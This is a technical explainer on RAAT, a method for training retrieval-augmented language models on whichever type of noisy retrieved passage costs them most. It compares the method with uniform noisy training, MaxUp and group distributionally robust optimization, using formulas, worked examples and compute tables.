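# Training retrieval-augmented language models on the costliest type of retrieval noise

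## Background: answering from retrieved passages, and three kinds of bad passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches text from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and a language model reads it before answering a question. This gives the model facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since. But the search can return bad passages. Some have nothing to do with the question, some are on the right subject but lack the answer, and some are factually wrong. Reading them can make the model's answer worse than it would have been with no retrieved text.

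A model can learn to handle bad passages if its training includes them. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, sorted bad passages into three types and proposed a training method called Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT). For each training question, RAAT measures how badly the model does with each type, then trains it on the type it handles worst.

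### How a retrieved passage reaches the model

Sharma's survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides a retrieval-augmented system into three modules. A query encoder turns the question into a form suitable for search, usually a vector. A retriever compares that form with the passages in the collection and returns a ranked list of the best matches. A generator, an ordinary pretrained language model, writes an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. Fang and colleagues use the simplest arrangement, which puts the retrieved text and the question into one prompt. The generator gets no separate signal about which passage to trust.

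Suppose a model is asked the invented question "Which river does the Tarnby Viaduct cross?", and the answer, also invented, is "River Oswin". A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a passage about the viaduct's engineer may match about as well as one that names the river. The retriever also returns its usual number of passages when the collection doesn't contain the answer, and it cannot detect that a well-matched passage is false.

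Retrievers often miss the answer. Fang and colleagues used a neural retriever called DPR to fetch ten Wikipedia passages for each question in three standard sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ). They kept only questions for which at least two of the ten passages contained the answer. This left 1,833 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, 62% of those in TriviaQA and 52% of those in WebQ. RAAT's benchmark therefore covers only questions on which retrieval had gone fairly well.

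*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a test that shows how much bad retrieval can hurt accuracy. The test used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, on 500 Natural Questions items and scored it by exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The model scored 23.6% without any passages and 43.2% with one passage that contained the answer. Adding nine useless passages to that one lowered the score to 26.6%. With only useless passages, the model scored 8.0%, about a third of its score without any passages.

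### Fine-tuning and the generation loss

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general body of text, on a smaller set of examples for one task. Here an example consists of an input x′ (the question with its passages) and a reference answer y. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The generation loss is the average negative log-probability of the reference answer's tokens:

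$$\mathcal{L}' = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and pₜ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to the t-th token of y, given x′ and the earlier tokens of y. Dividing by n keeps a long answer from having a higher loss merely because it is long. The loss is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Each training step changes θ slightly to lower the loss.

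Suppose the answer "River Oswin" is two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 when its prompt contains a good passage. The loss is (0.105 + 0.223) / 2, or about 0.16. Adding a second passage that names a different river might lower the probability of "Oswin" to 0.1, which would raise the loss to about 1.20. The question, answer and parameters are the same in both cases, so the difference between the two losses is a fair measure of how much the added passage hurt the model's prediction.

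### The golden passage and three types of noise

A golden passage is a retrieved passage that contains the correct answer. For the viaduct it might read: "The Tarnby Viaduct, finished in 1871, carries the railway over the River Oswin on eleven stone arches." RAAT builds four inputs, or context versions, for each question. One holds the golden passage alone, and each of the others adds one type of noise to it:

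- **Irrelevant noise** is a passage unrelated to the question: "Snow leopards hunt at dusk and dawn, mostly above the tree line."
- **Relevant noise** is a passage on the question's topic that does not contain the answer: "Thomas Hale designed the Tarnby Viaduct for a coal company, which sold it in 1902."
- **Counterfactual noise** is a passage that states a wrong answer: "From the towpath, walkers can watch trains on the Tarnby Viaduct cross the River Lenn."

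The golden passage stays in all four versions, so the model always has the correct answer in front of it. Noise can distract the model from that answer, but counterfactual noise also adds a competing one. A reader who knew nothing about Tarnby would have two rivers to choose from and no good reason to prefer either.

For relevant noise, Fang and colleagues took the passage most pertinent to the question from the ten that DPR returned, excluding any that contained the answer. For irrelevant noise, they picked a random passage from another question's results. For counterfactual noise, they chose one of two golden passages at random and replaced the answer in it with a false one. According to the GitHub account that hosts the paper's code and data (calubkk, 2024), ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and passages counted as golden if a pattern match found the answer's text in them.

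That match can mislabel passages in both directions. A list of fishing spots near Tarnby could mention the River Oswin and count as golden without saying what the viaduct crosses, while a passage that used an older name for the river would count as noise even though it answered the question. Kim (2025) used much the same rule in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* and acknowledged that it was a heuristic, since a passage with the answer string counts as evidence whether or not it supports the answer.

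### What each type costs

Fang and colleagues first tested six models on the four context versions zero-shot, meaning without any fine-tuning. The test set had 1,000 questions from each of the three datasets. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Model | Golden alone | With irrelevant noise | With relevant noise | With counterfactual noise |
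|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 69.27 | 63.25 | 62.27 | 62.07 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 71.43 | 70.05 | 65.97 | 63.91 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.57 | 61.48 | 55.50 | 53.26 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.45 | 66.71 | 61.88 | 58.65 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 73.98 | 72.24 | 70.65 | 69.00 |

Irrelevant noise lowered the score of LLaMA-2 7B, the model they later fine-tuned, by 9.4 points, relevant noise by 12.5 and counterfactual noise by 13.8. The three types rank in the same order in all six rows, but the gaps between them vary a good deal. LLaMA-2 13B lost six or seven points with every type, while Qwen 7B lost one point with irrelevant noise and nine with counterfactual noise.

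These models are now old, and later measurements agree with the table only in part. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to RAAT's conditions. It tested Llama-3 8B on seven question sets. With the golden passage alone, the model answered 86.57% correctly. Relevant noise lowered this slightly to 85.37%, and irrelevant noise raised it slightly to 88.73%. Counterfactual noise cut it to 45.58%, below the 51.58% the model reached with no passages at all. The test was multiple choice, with two false answers among the four options, which probably made the false passages more damaging than they would be if the model wrote its own answers. But the drop is too large for the format to explain all of it.

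In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the same three types of noise to a golden passage, but measured whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average mismatch for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.09 with the golden passage alone, about 0.14 with relevant noise and 0.16 with irrelevant noise. With counterfactual noise it was between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the position of the golden passage. Irrelevant noise did slightly more harm than relevant noise, the reverse of the order found in 2024.

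Noise also hurts larger reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help, and so are similar to relevant noise. It had no counterfactual condition for question answering. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 with no distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with hard negatives. This lenient score counts a question as correct if any of several attempts succeeds. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern on another set, MultiHop-RAG, where random documents lowered its score from 70.0 to 41.0 and hard negatives lowered it only to 63.3.

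Counterfactual noise is the most harmful type wherever researchers have tested all three side by side, often by a wide margin. Which of the other two is more harmful depends on the model and the questions.

### Other ways of sorting bad passages

The three-way split is one convention among several. Wu and colleagues define seven types in their benchmark, the Noise RAG Benchmark. Their "counterfactual", "supportive" and "semantic" types correspond to RAAT's counterfactual, relevant and irrelevant noise. The other four cover spelling errors, stray links or code, strings of words that form no sentence, and questions that rest on a false premise. Wu and colleagues also group the types by effect and call some beneficial, because off-topic text, stray code and meaningless strings tended to raise accuracy a little.

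Kim keeps only two classes, passages that lack the answer and passages with factual errors, because training against many types takes a lot of computation and some passages fit several types. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) puts counterfactual and relevant noise in one class, "distracting", which covers both passages that contradict the answer and passages that only discuss the same entities. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, vary two properties of a passage separately, its wording and whether it contains the answer.

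The choice of noise types matters for any method that trains on the type with the highest loss, because it can only pick from the types someone has defined. Each added type also requires computing one more loss for every question.

### Training on a mix fixed in advance

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) first tried filtering, using a small model to check whether a passage supported the proposed answer. If it did not, the language model answered from memory. The filter prevented harm but also discarded useful passages. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 13B on a mixture of passages, an approach that later papers call RetRobust. At each step, the training example included, with equal probability, the search engine's top result, a low-ranked result (around ninth place on average) or a random passage from another question's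 results. For Natural Questions, 1,000 examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages.

Each RetRobust example holds one retrieved result per question, so the model has to answer from memory when that result is useless. RAAT's context versions always include the golden passage too, and the model's task is to find it. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticizes RetRobust and its successors for using a single training objective for both wholly irrelevant and partly relevant passages, although the model should ignore the wholly irrelevant ones and extract what it can from the rest.

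Uniform noisy training puts all four context versions of every question into the training set with equal weight instead of drawing versions at random, so 4,500 questions become 18,000 examples. Fang and colleagues call it RALM-multiple, and it is the strongest of their baselines.

Researchers still mix noise into training, with uneven results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a base model's technical report, reports that documents without the answer lowered the model's scores by 30–40% relative to no documents, and that training on question-answer examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a broad set of mathematics, coding and chat tasks with distractors added, its MuSiQue score with random documents fell from 60.4 to 28.7. They attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites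 older abilities.

Results like these fit the complaint from which RAAT starts. Fang and colleagues argue that noisy training depends heavily on the make-up of the training set, that the wrong noise can make a model overfit, and that finding the right types and amounts takes a great deal of trial and error. The difficulty is plain once the mix is written as a weighted sum of the four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = w_g\mathcal{L}'_g + w_r\mathcal{L}'_r + w_i\mathcal{L}'_i + w_c\mathcal{L}'_c$$

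The subscripts stand for the golden passage alone and for the versions with relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual noise. Uniform noisy training sets every weight to 1/4. Finding out whether other weights work better requires a search, and even with the golden version's weight fixed, trying five values for each of the other three takes 125 fine-tuning runs. The best weights for one model may not suit another, because the harm from each type of noise varies so much between models. The weights also stay fixed as the model changes during training. Once it has learned to ignore the passage about snow leopards, more examples of that type teach it little.

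Equal weights, however, need no tuning, so a method that chooses the noise automatically is justified only if it outperforms uniform noisy training. RAAT's central rule, worst-case selection, replaces the fixed weights by training the model, for each question, on whichever of the four context versions has the highest loss.

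## How the costliest noise type is selected and trained on

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average loss over all training examples. RAAT lowers a different average: for each question it takes only the highest of the four losses, one per context version, and averages those. Written with the subscripts of the mixed loss, the objective of Fang and colleagues is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{k\,\in\,\{g,\,r,\,i,\,c\}} \mathcal{L}'_{k,j}(\theta)$$

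N is the number of training questions, and ℒ′ with subscripts k and j is the generation loss on context version k of question j.

The formula takes the maximum separately for each question and then averages over questions, so the model may train on relevant noise for one question and counterfactual noise for the next. Uniform noisy training uses a mean instead of the maximum. In terms of the four weights in the mixed loss, worst-case selection gives the version with the highest loss a weight of 1 and the others 0, and the selected version can change between questions and between passes through the data.

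This form of objective comes from adversarial training, which alternates between altering an input to make the model's error as large as possible and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on the altered input. For images, finding the worst alteration is hard because an attacker can change every pixel by any small amount. RAAT only has to compare the model's error on four versions of the input. One version contains only the golden passage, so the version with the largest error may contain no noise. That should be uncommon but is plausible, since Llama-3 8B did slightly better with irrelevant noise than without it in the test by Wu and colleagues.

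### One training step

A forward pass runs the model on an input and yields a loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which records how fast the loss would change with each parameter. For each question, a RAAT step goes like this:

1. Build the four context versions from stored passages.
2. Run a forward pass on each version and compute its generation loss under the current parameters.
3. Find the highest of the four losses and the lowest.
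4. Combine those two into a single training loss.
5. Run a backward pass on that loss and update the parameters.

The training loss in step 4 is the highest loss plus the spread penalty, which is the squared difference between the highest and lowest losses, multiplied by a weight w:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}'_{\max} + w\,(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} - \mathcal{L}'_{\min})^2, \qquad w = 0.1$$

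In the full method, Fang and colleagues double this quantity and add a second loss from a small classifier that learns to identify the type of noise in the input.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on four A100 GPUs, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and an input length of 512 tokens. Training ran for two epochs over the 4,500 questions, in 9,000 updates of one question each. Because each question appears only twice, at most two of its four versions can be selected as the maximum. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training*, have since investigated whether the benefit of such complex training shrinks as language models become more powerful.

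In a hypothetical example, one training question has a loss of 0.1 with the golden passage alone, 0.2 with irrelevant noise, 1.0 with relevant noise and 0.4 with counterfactual noise. A loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct answer tokens a geometric mean probability of about 0.90, while a loss of 1.0 means about 0.37. So the model does very well on this question with the golden passage alone, but much worse with relevant noise, which is a passage on the same topic.

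The method selects relevant noise because it has the highest loss. The highest and lowest losses differ by 0.9, so the penalty is 0.9², or 0.81, which weighting reduces to 0.081. Adding this to the highest loss gives a training loss of 1.081. Uniform noisy training would have used the mean of the four losses, 0.425.

RAAT is adaptive in that the noise type it selects for a question can change during training. The model updates on question 1, and by the second epoch its loss on that question with relevant noise may have fallen to 0.3. If the loss with counterfactual noise is still 0.4, RAAT now selects counterfactual noise.

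### The gradient of the spread penalty

Fang and colleagues added the penalty to keep the model from overfitting to one type of noise, and they describe it as a way to reduce the variance among the losses. The gradient gives a more exact account of what it does. Write Δ for the difference between the highest and lowest losses. Differentiating the training loss with respect to the parameters gives

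$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = (1 + 2w\Delta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}'_{\max} \;-\; 2w\Delta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}'_{\min}$$

For question 1, 2wΔ is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. The gradient of the version with relevant noise therefore gets a weight of 1.18, and the gradient of the version with only the golden passage gets −0.18. The other two versions do not appear in the formula.

| Context version | Loss | Weight in uniform noisy training | Weight with the highest loss only | Weight with the spread penalty added |
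|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.18 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| With relevant noise | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.18 |
| With counterfactual noise | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A negative weight means that the update raises the loss. Read literally, then, the formula makes the model worse on the easiest version of the question and better on the hardest. The penalty shrinks whenever the gap between these two losses narrows, whether the higher one falls or the lower one rises. It does nothing directly for the middle two versions, although one might expect a term against overfitting to a single type to help them. It can reduce the highest loss faster, so that another version becomes the costliest sooner.

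If the penalty used the variance of all four losses, the middle two would get some weight, but with the wrong sign, because the derivative of a variance is negative for every loss below the mean. In question 1 the mean is 0.425, so the golden, irrelevant and counterfactual versions would all get small negative weights and only the relevant one a positive weight. Any penalty on spread alone has this problem, because it doesn't favor low losses over high ones. In RAAT, only the first term, the highest loss, does that.

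How much damage the negative weight does is less clear than its sign. All four versions share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one changes the others too. Let g_r be the gradient of the loss with relevant noise and g_g the gradient with the golden passage alone. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one update on question 1 changes the golden loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\left(1.18\; g_r \cdot g_g \;-\; 0.18\,\lVert g_g\rVert^2\right)$$

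The dot product g_r · g_g is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The golden loss rises only if that product is less than about 0.15 times the squared length of g_g. The two inputs share the same question, answer and golden passage, so the product probably exceeds that threshold most of the time. The golden loss then falls despite its negative weight, though by less than it would without that weight. When the golden loss is already near zero, its gradient also tends to be small, so an update changes the loss little in either direction.

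The penalty's effect also depends on the gap between the highest and lowest losses. A gap of 0.1 shifts only 0.02 of weight between them. A gap of 5 would shift a full unit, giving weights of 2 and −1, but the model would have to give the correct tokens probabilities under 1% on one version. The penalty therefore matters most on questions that the model answers badly with one type of noise and well otherwise, and it disappears as the four losses converge.

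All of this assumes that the gradient passes through the lowest loss. Training software can "detach" a value, treating it as a constant during the backward pass. If the lowest loss is detached, the version with only the golden passage gets a weight of 0 instead of −0.18, and the version with relevant noise still gets 1.18. The penalty would then enlarge the update on questions with a wide gap but never push any loss up. The training loss is 1.081 either way.

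Fang and colleagues do not specify whether they detached it, either in the paper or in the README for their code, so it is unclear which version produced the published results. Removing the penalty lowered the trained model's scores with irrelevant noise, so the penalty had some practical effect, but either version could have had that effect.

### Choosing examples during training

Fang and colleagues present RAAT as a move from offline to online data augmentation, a distinction they take from *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021). Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. In the offline kind that Ivgi and Berant describe, a researcher trains a model, looks for altered examples that fool it, and then trains a new model once on the originals plus those examples. The online kind looks for altered examples that fool the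 current model at each training step, and these make up half of each batch, with original text as the other half.

They replaced words with synonyms, such as "amazing" with "extraordinary" in a film review. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still gets right after a search through up to 2,000 rewrites per attack method. The table gives their results for IMDB, a set of long film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

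| Training method | Robust accuracy, IMDB | Robust accuracy, BoolQ | Training time, IMDB | Training time, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 41.2 | 50.0 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Offline, 12 random rewrites of each example | 60.1 | 63.0 | ×11.5 | ×13.2 |
| Offline, rewrites found by search | 54.3 | 62.3 | ×60.0 | ×63.2 |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random rewrites | 68.5 | 66.0 | ×249.3 | ×280.4 |
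| Online, rewrites found by search | 78.9 | 68.7 | ×270.7 | ×215.9 |

The method in the fourth row is the most similar to RAAT. At each step, Ivgi and Berant ran 1,000 random rewrites through the current model and kept the one for which the model gave the right answer the lowest probability. This rewrite also has the highest loss, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The method beat every offline method on both datasets, which supports choosing examples during training.

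The method in the second row resembles uniform noisy training. It adds a dozen random rewrites without using the model to choose them, yet it did better on both datasets than the offline search, which takes more computation. On BoolQ it came within 3 points of the online method that keeps the worst of 1,000 rewrites, in about a twentieth of the time. On a third dataset, SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, a dozen random rewrites scored 84.2 and the worst of 1,000 scored 84.9. An SST-2 sentence has only about 28 permitted rewrites on average, so a dozen random ones already cover a good share of them.

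RAAT has four candidates per question, and uniform noisy training uses all four. If the pattern in Ivgi and Berant's results carries over, there is less to gain from choosing the worst candidate when the alternative is to train on every one. The comparison is loose, since synonyms and false passages are very different alterations, and a model already does fairly well on SST-2 with no altered examples (80.5). Still, the big gains from online training in the table come from spaces with an enormous number of possible rewrites, whereas RAAT chooses among only four candidates.

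RAAT is also not fully online, because its passages are fixed before training begins. According to the README, Fang and colleagues' benchmark can hold several passages of each noise type for a question, but they made one selection in advance and stored it in a file so that others could reproduce their results. The model therefore gets the same four inputs for a question in both epochs, and only the choice among them depends on the model. Other methods train an attacker to write the passages; Ren, Luo and colleagues, in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use adversarial reinforcement learning because they find that fine-tuning on predetermined noisy contexts adapts too poorly to long inputs.

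### MaxUp and the worst augmented copy

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) is a closer precedent, from outside language-model retrieval, for selecting from a handful of ready candidates. It makes m randomly altered copies of each training example and minimizes the highest loss among them. This objective is RAAT's first term with different candidates. Gong, Ren and colleagues also state that the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the worst copy, so the software only has to find the copy with the highest loss and train on it as an ordinary example.

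MaxUp draws its copies from a single random process, so no copy belongs to a named type. In most of their experiments on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Gong and colleagues used four copies per image, each made by pasting patches from other training images into the original (a technique called CutMix). Compared with CutMix alone, MaxUp raised accuracy on each of seven image models by a modest 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, for example from 78.6% to 78.9% on ResNet-50.

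Gong and colleagues also have a theoretical explanation of why the maximum should behave differently from the mean. Suppose the copies differ from the original x by small random (Gaussian) noise of size σ. The expected highest loss among m copies is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) + c\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)\rVert + O(\sigma^2)$$

where c grows in proportion to σ√(log m). The middle term measures how sharply the loss changes when the input changes, so minimizing the whole expression makes the model less sensitive to its input. With the mean in place of the maximum, the middle term cancels, because random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Only terms of order σ² remain.

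This argument doesn't transfer directly to RAAT, because a passage about another river is not a small random change to the prompt, and the losses from the three types of noise need not scatter evenly around the golden loss. When they lie above it, as they usually do, the mean of the four losses also penalizes sensitivity to noise. Uniform noisy training therefore already has some of the effect that only the maximum provides in Gong and colleagues' setting.

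The MaxUp paper also distinguishes its method from online hard example mining, and this distinction does apply to RAAT. Hard example mining picks the hardest examples out of a batch of unrelated ones, which favours examples that are difficult in themselves. MaxUp compares copies of the same example, and RAAT compares versions of the same question, so each question contributes exactly one loss, its highest, to the average. Hard questions still produce larger losses and, as a rule, larger gradients, but they do not displace other questions.

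### Computing cost

MaxUp saves computation by needing a backward pass only for the worst copy, while training on the mean of m copies needs one for each. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, the computation per question for RAAT's four context versions is as follows.

| Training loss | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate cost |
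|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noisy training | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Highest loss only | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest loss and spread penalty, lowest loss detached | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest loss and spread penalty, lowest loss not detached | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Full RAAT, with the noise-classification loss | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Worst-case selection by itself should thus take about half as much compute as uniform noisy training. The program can identify the version it needs only after all four forward passes, so it must either keep the intermediate results of all four in memory or run the selected version forward again, which adds one unit. Gong and colleagues say that MaxUp introduces no significant overhead compared with standard training on a single copy. But by the same rule of thumb, standard training takes three units, so MaxUp with four copies takes about twice as long.

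The reduction in backward passes shrinks if the gradient also passes through the lowest loss, and it disappears in the full method. Fang and colleagues compute the noise-classification loss on all four context versions. This loss is meant to change the model's internal representations, so its gradient has to flow back through the model four times per question. Over 4,500 questions and two epochs, that makes 36,000 forward and 36,000 backward passes, the same as uniform noisy training. With the highest loss alone, RAAT would need only 9,000 backward passes.

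Under worst-case selection without the classifier, each added noise type requires one more forward pass per question, which is less computation than the three units it requires under uniform noisy training. The difference would matter with a finer classification, such as the seven types of Wu and colleagues. Those types, plus a version with only the golden passage, would make eight context versions, which would take 10 units under worst-case selection and 24 under uniform noisy training. With only three types of noise and the classifier included, RAAT saves no training computation over uniform noisy training. It can still avoid the search for good weights, although the weight of its spread penalty and the balance between its generation and classification losses also need tuning.

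## How this relates to group distributionally robust optimization

RAAT's rule of training on the highest loss resembles group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), an earlier method for models that do well on average but badly on one recognizable part of their data. Group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimizes the highest average loss among groups of data that the researcher defines in advance.

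One of Sagawa and colleagues' test cases was natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, contradictions contain words like "never" and "nobody" unusually often. A model can therefore score well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, but it then fails on pairs where a sentence containing "never" follows from the first. They split the data into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of a negation word. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

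### The worst mixture is a single group

"Distributionally robust" means that the model should still do well when its test data differ in make-up from its training data. Sagawa and colleagues limit these differences to the proportions of the groups. The test data may be any mixture in which group g has a share q_g, as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. If the model's average loss on group g is ℒ̄_g, its loss on a mixture is the average of the group losses weighted by the shares. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst mixture:

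$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g} q_g\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Suppose three groups have average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An equal mixture of the last two has a loss of 0.7, and moving weight from the second group to the third raises the loss until it reaches 0.9, when the third group has all the weight. So a model with a low loss on its worst group also has a low loss on every mixture, and training doesn't have to search through mixtures. Training does require a group label for each example, but testing doesn't.

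### An online algorithm with one weight per group

Computing every group's average loss before each update would take a pass through the whole training set. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues avoids this by keeping a running weight for each group, equal at the start. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example.
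3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model with the gradient of ℓ, scaled by the group's new weight.

The step size η_q controls how fast the weights move. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, write the same kind of update for the case where every group's average loss is available at step t:

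$$q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g\big)}{\sum_{h} q_h^{(t-1)}\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_h\big)}$$

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so with equal starting weights a group's weight depends on the sum of all its past losses. A group that has had high losses for many steps keeps a large weight even after one step with a low loss. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. They also proved that, for convex losses, the error of their own algorithm shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, but the algorithm worked well in their experiments and changed the running time by less than 5%.

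Researchers have since adapted group DRO to language models, and some have changed the update. *STaR-DRO* (2026), on fine-tuning models to produce structured output, criticizes exponential weights because they give every group some weight, even the easy ones, and can become extreme when group sizes are very unequal. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that exponential weights in effect replace the exact maximum with a softened one. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), on answering questions about EU financial regulation, describes a variant that trains on preferences between answers and also scales the weights by group size so that small groups aren't neglected.

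### Noise types as groups

To apply group DRO to retrieval noise, let each group be all N training questions in one context version. RAAT's training data then form four groups of 4,500 examples. The average loss of version k is the mean of its losses over the questions, and group DRO minimizes the highest of the four averages:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{k\,\in\,\{g,\,r,\,i,\,c\}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}'_{k,j}(\theta)$$

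Group distributionally robust optimization minimizes the highest average loss of any group. Leaving aside its spread penalty and noise classifier, Fang and colleagues' RAAT instead minimizes the average of each question's highest loss.

RAAT's value is never smaller than group DRO's. For any version k and any question j, the loss on version k is at most the highest of that question's four losses. Averaging both sides over all questions gives

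$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}'_{k,j} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\max_{h}\mathcal{L}'_{h,j}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on k, so the inequality also holds for the version with the highest average, and group DRO minimizes that average.

The two values are equal only when one version has the highest loss, possibly tied, on every question. If k is the version with the highest average loss, the difference between the two values is the average, over questions, of each question's highest loss minus its loss on version k. None of these differences is negative, so their average is zero only if all of them are zero.

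### Two questions compared

Suppose that the training set consists of question 1 from the earlier example and a second question, whose costliest type is counterfactual noise.

| Context version | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| With irrelevant noise | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| With relevant noise | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| With counterfactual noise | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

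The three objectives give these two questions different values and train on different versions of them:

| Objective | Value | Question 1 trains on | Question 2 trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (uniform noisy training) | 0.475 | All four versions equally | All four versions equally |
| Group DRO | 0.8 | Counterfactual noise | Counterfactual noise |
| RAAT, highest loss only | 1.1 | Relevant noise | Counterfactual noise |

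Group DRO trains question 1 on counterfactual noise, where its loss is 0.4, instead of relevant noise, where its loss is 1.0. It does this only because question 2's loss of 1.2 gives counterfactual noise the highest average loss, by 0.05. RAAT avoids this because it trains each question according to that question's own losses.

The online algorithm shifts weight more gradually than the exact objective. With equal starting weights and an illustrative step size of 1, one update with the four averages gives relevant noise a weight of 0.31 and counterfactual noise 0.33. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would be 0.38 and 0.62, and the other two versions would have under 0.01 in total. Question 1 would then still get a good deal of training on relevant noise. But both questions would have the same weights, which would suit each question less well than its own weights.

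Group DRO, however, needs a forward and a backward pass on only one version of one question per step, because its group weights already reflect past losses. One epoch over all 18,000 examples therefore takes about as much computation as uniform noisy training. RAAT can't reuse past losses in this way, because a question's losses from the first epoch may be out of date by the second.

### Can a fixed mix do the same?

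Sagawa and colleagues show that when the losses are convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. Group DRO is then a compute-intensive way of finding good fixed weights for the mixed loss. This can fail when the losses are non-convex. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing the weighted loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 for any choice of weights.

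Language models have non-convex losses, so a search over fixed weights may miss the group DRO solution because no fixed weights lead to it. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens in real fine-tuning. RAAT's objective adds a further obstacle because different weights suit questions 1 and 2, while the mixed loss has only one set of weights for the whole training set.

### An adversary that chooses for each question

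Researchers often describe worst-case objectives in terms of an adversary who tries to make the model fail. In group DRO, the adversary picks one mixture of noise types and applies it to every question, whereas in RAAT the adversary can pick a different type for each question after seeing the model's losses. With four versions of each of 4,500 questions, group DRO's adversary has four pure strategies and RAAT's has 4 to the power 4,500, including those four.

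Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined this kind of adversary for image classifiers. They compared two ways to train on several types of alteration, such as faint noise over the whole picture or a small rotation. The "max" strategy trains on whichever altered copy of an image has the highest loss, as RAAT does with context versions. The "avg" strategy trains on all the altered copies, like uniform noisy training. Each strategy has a matching error rate, which makes the difference easy to see.

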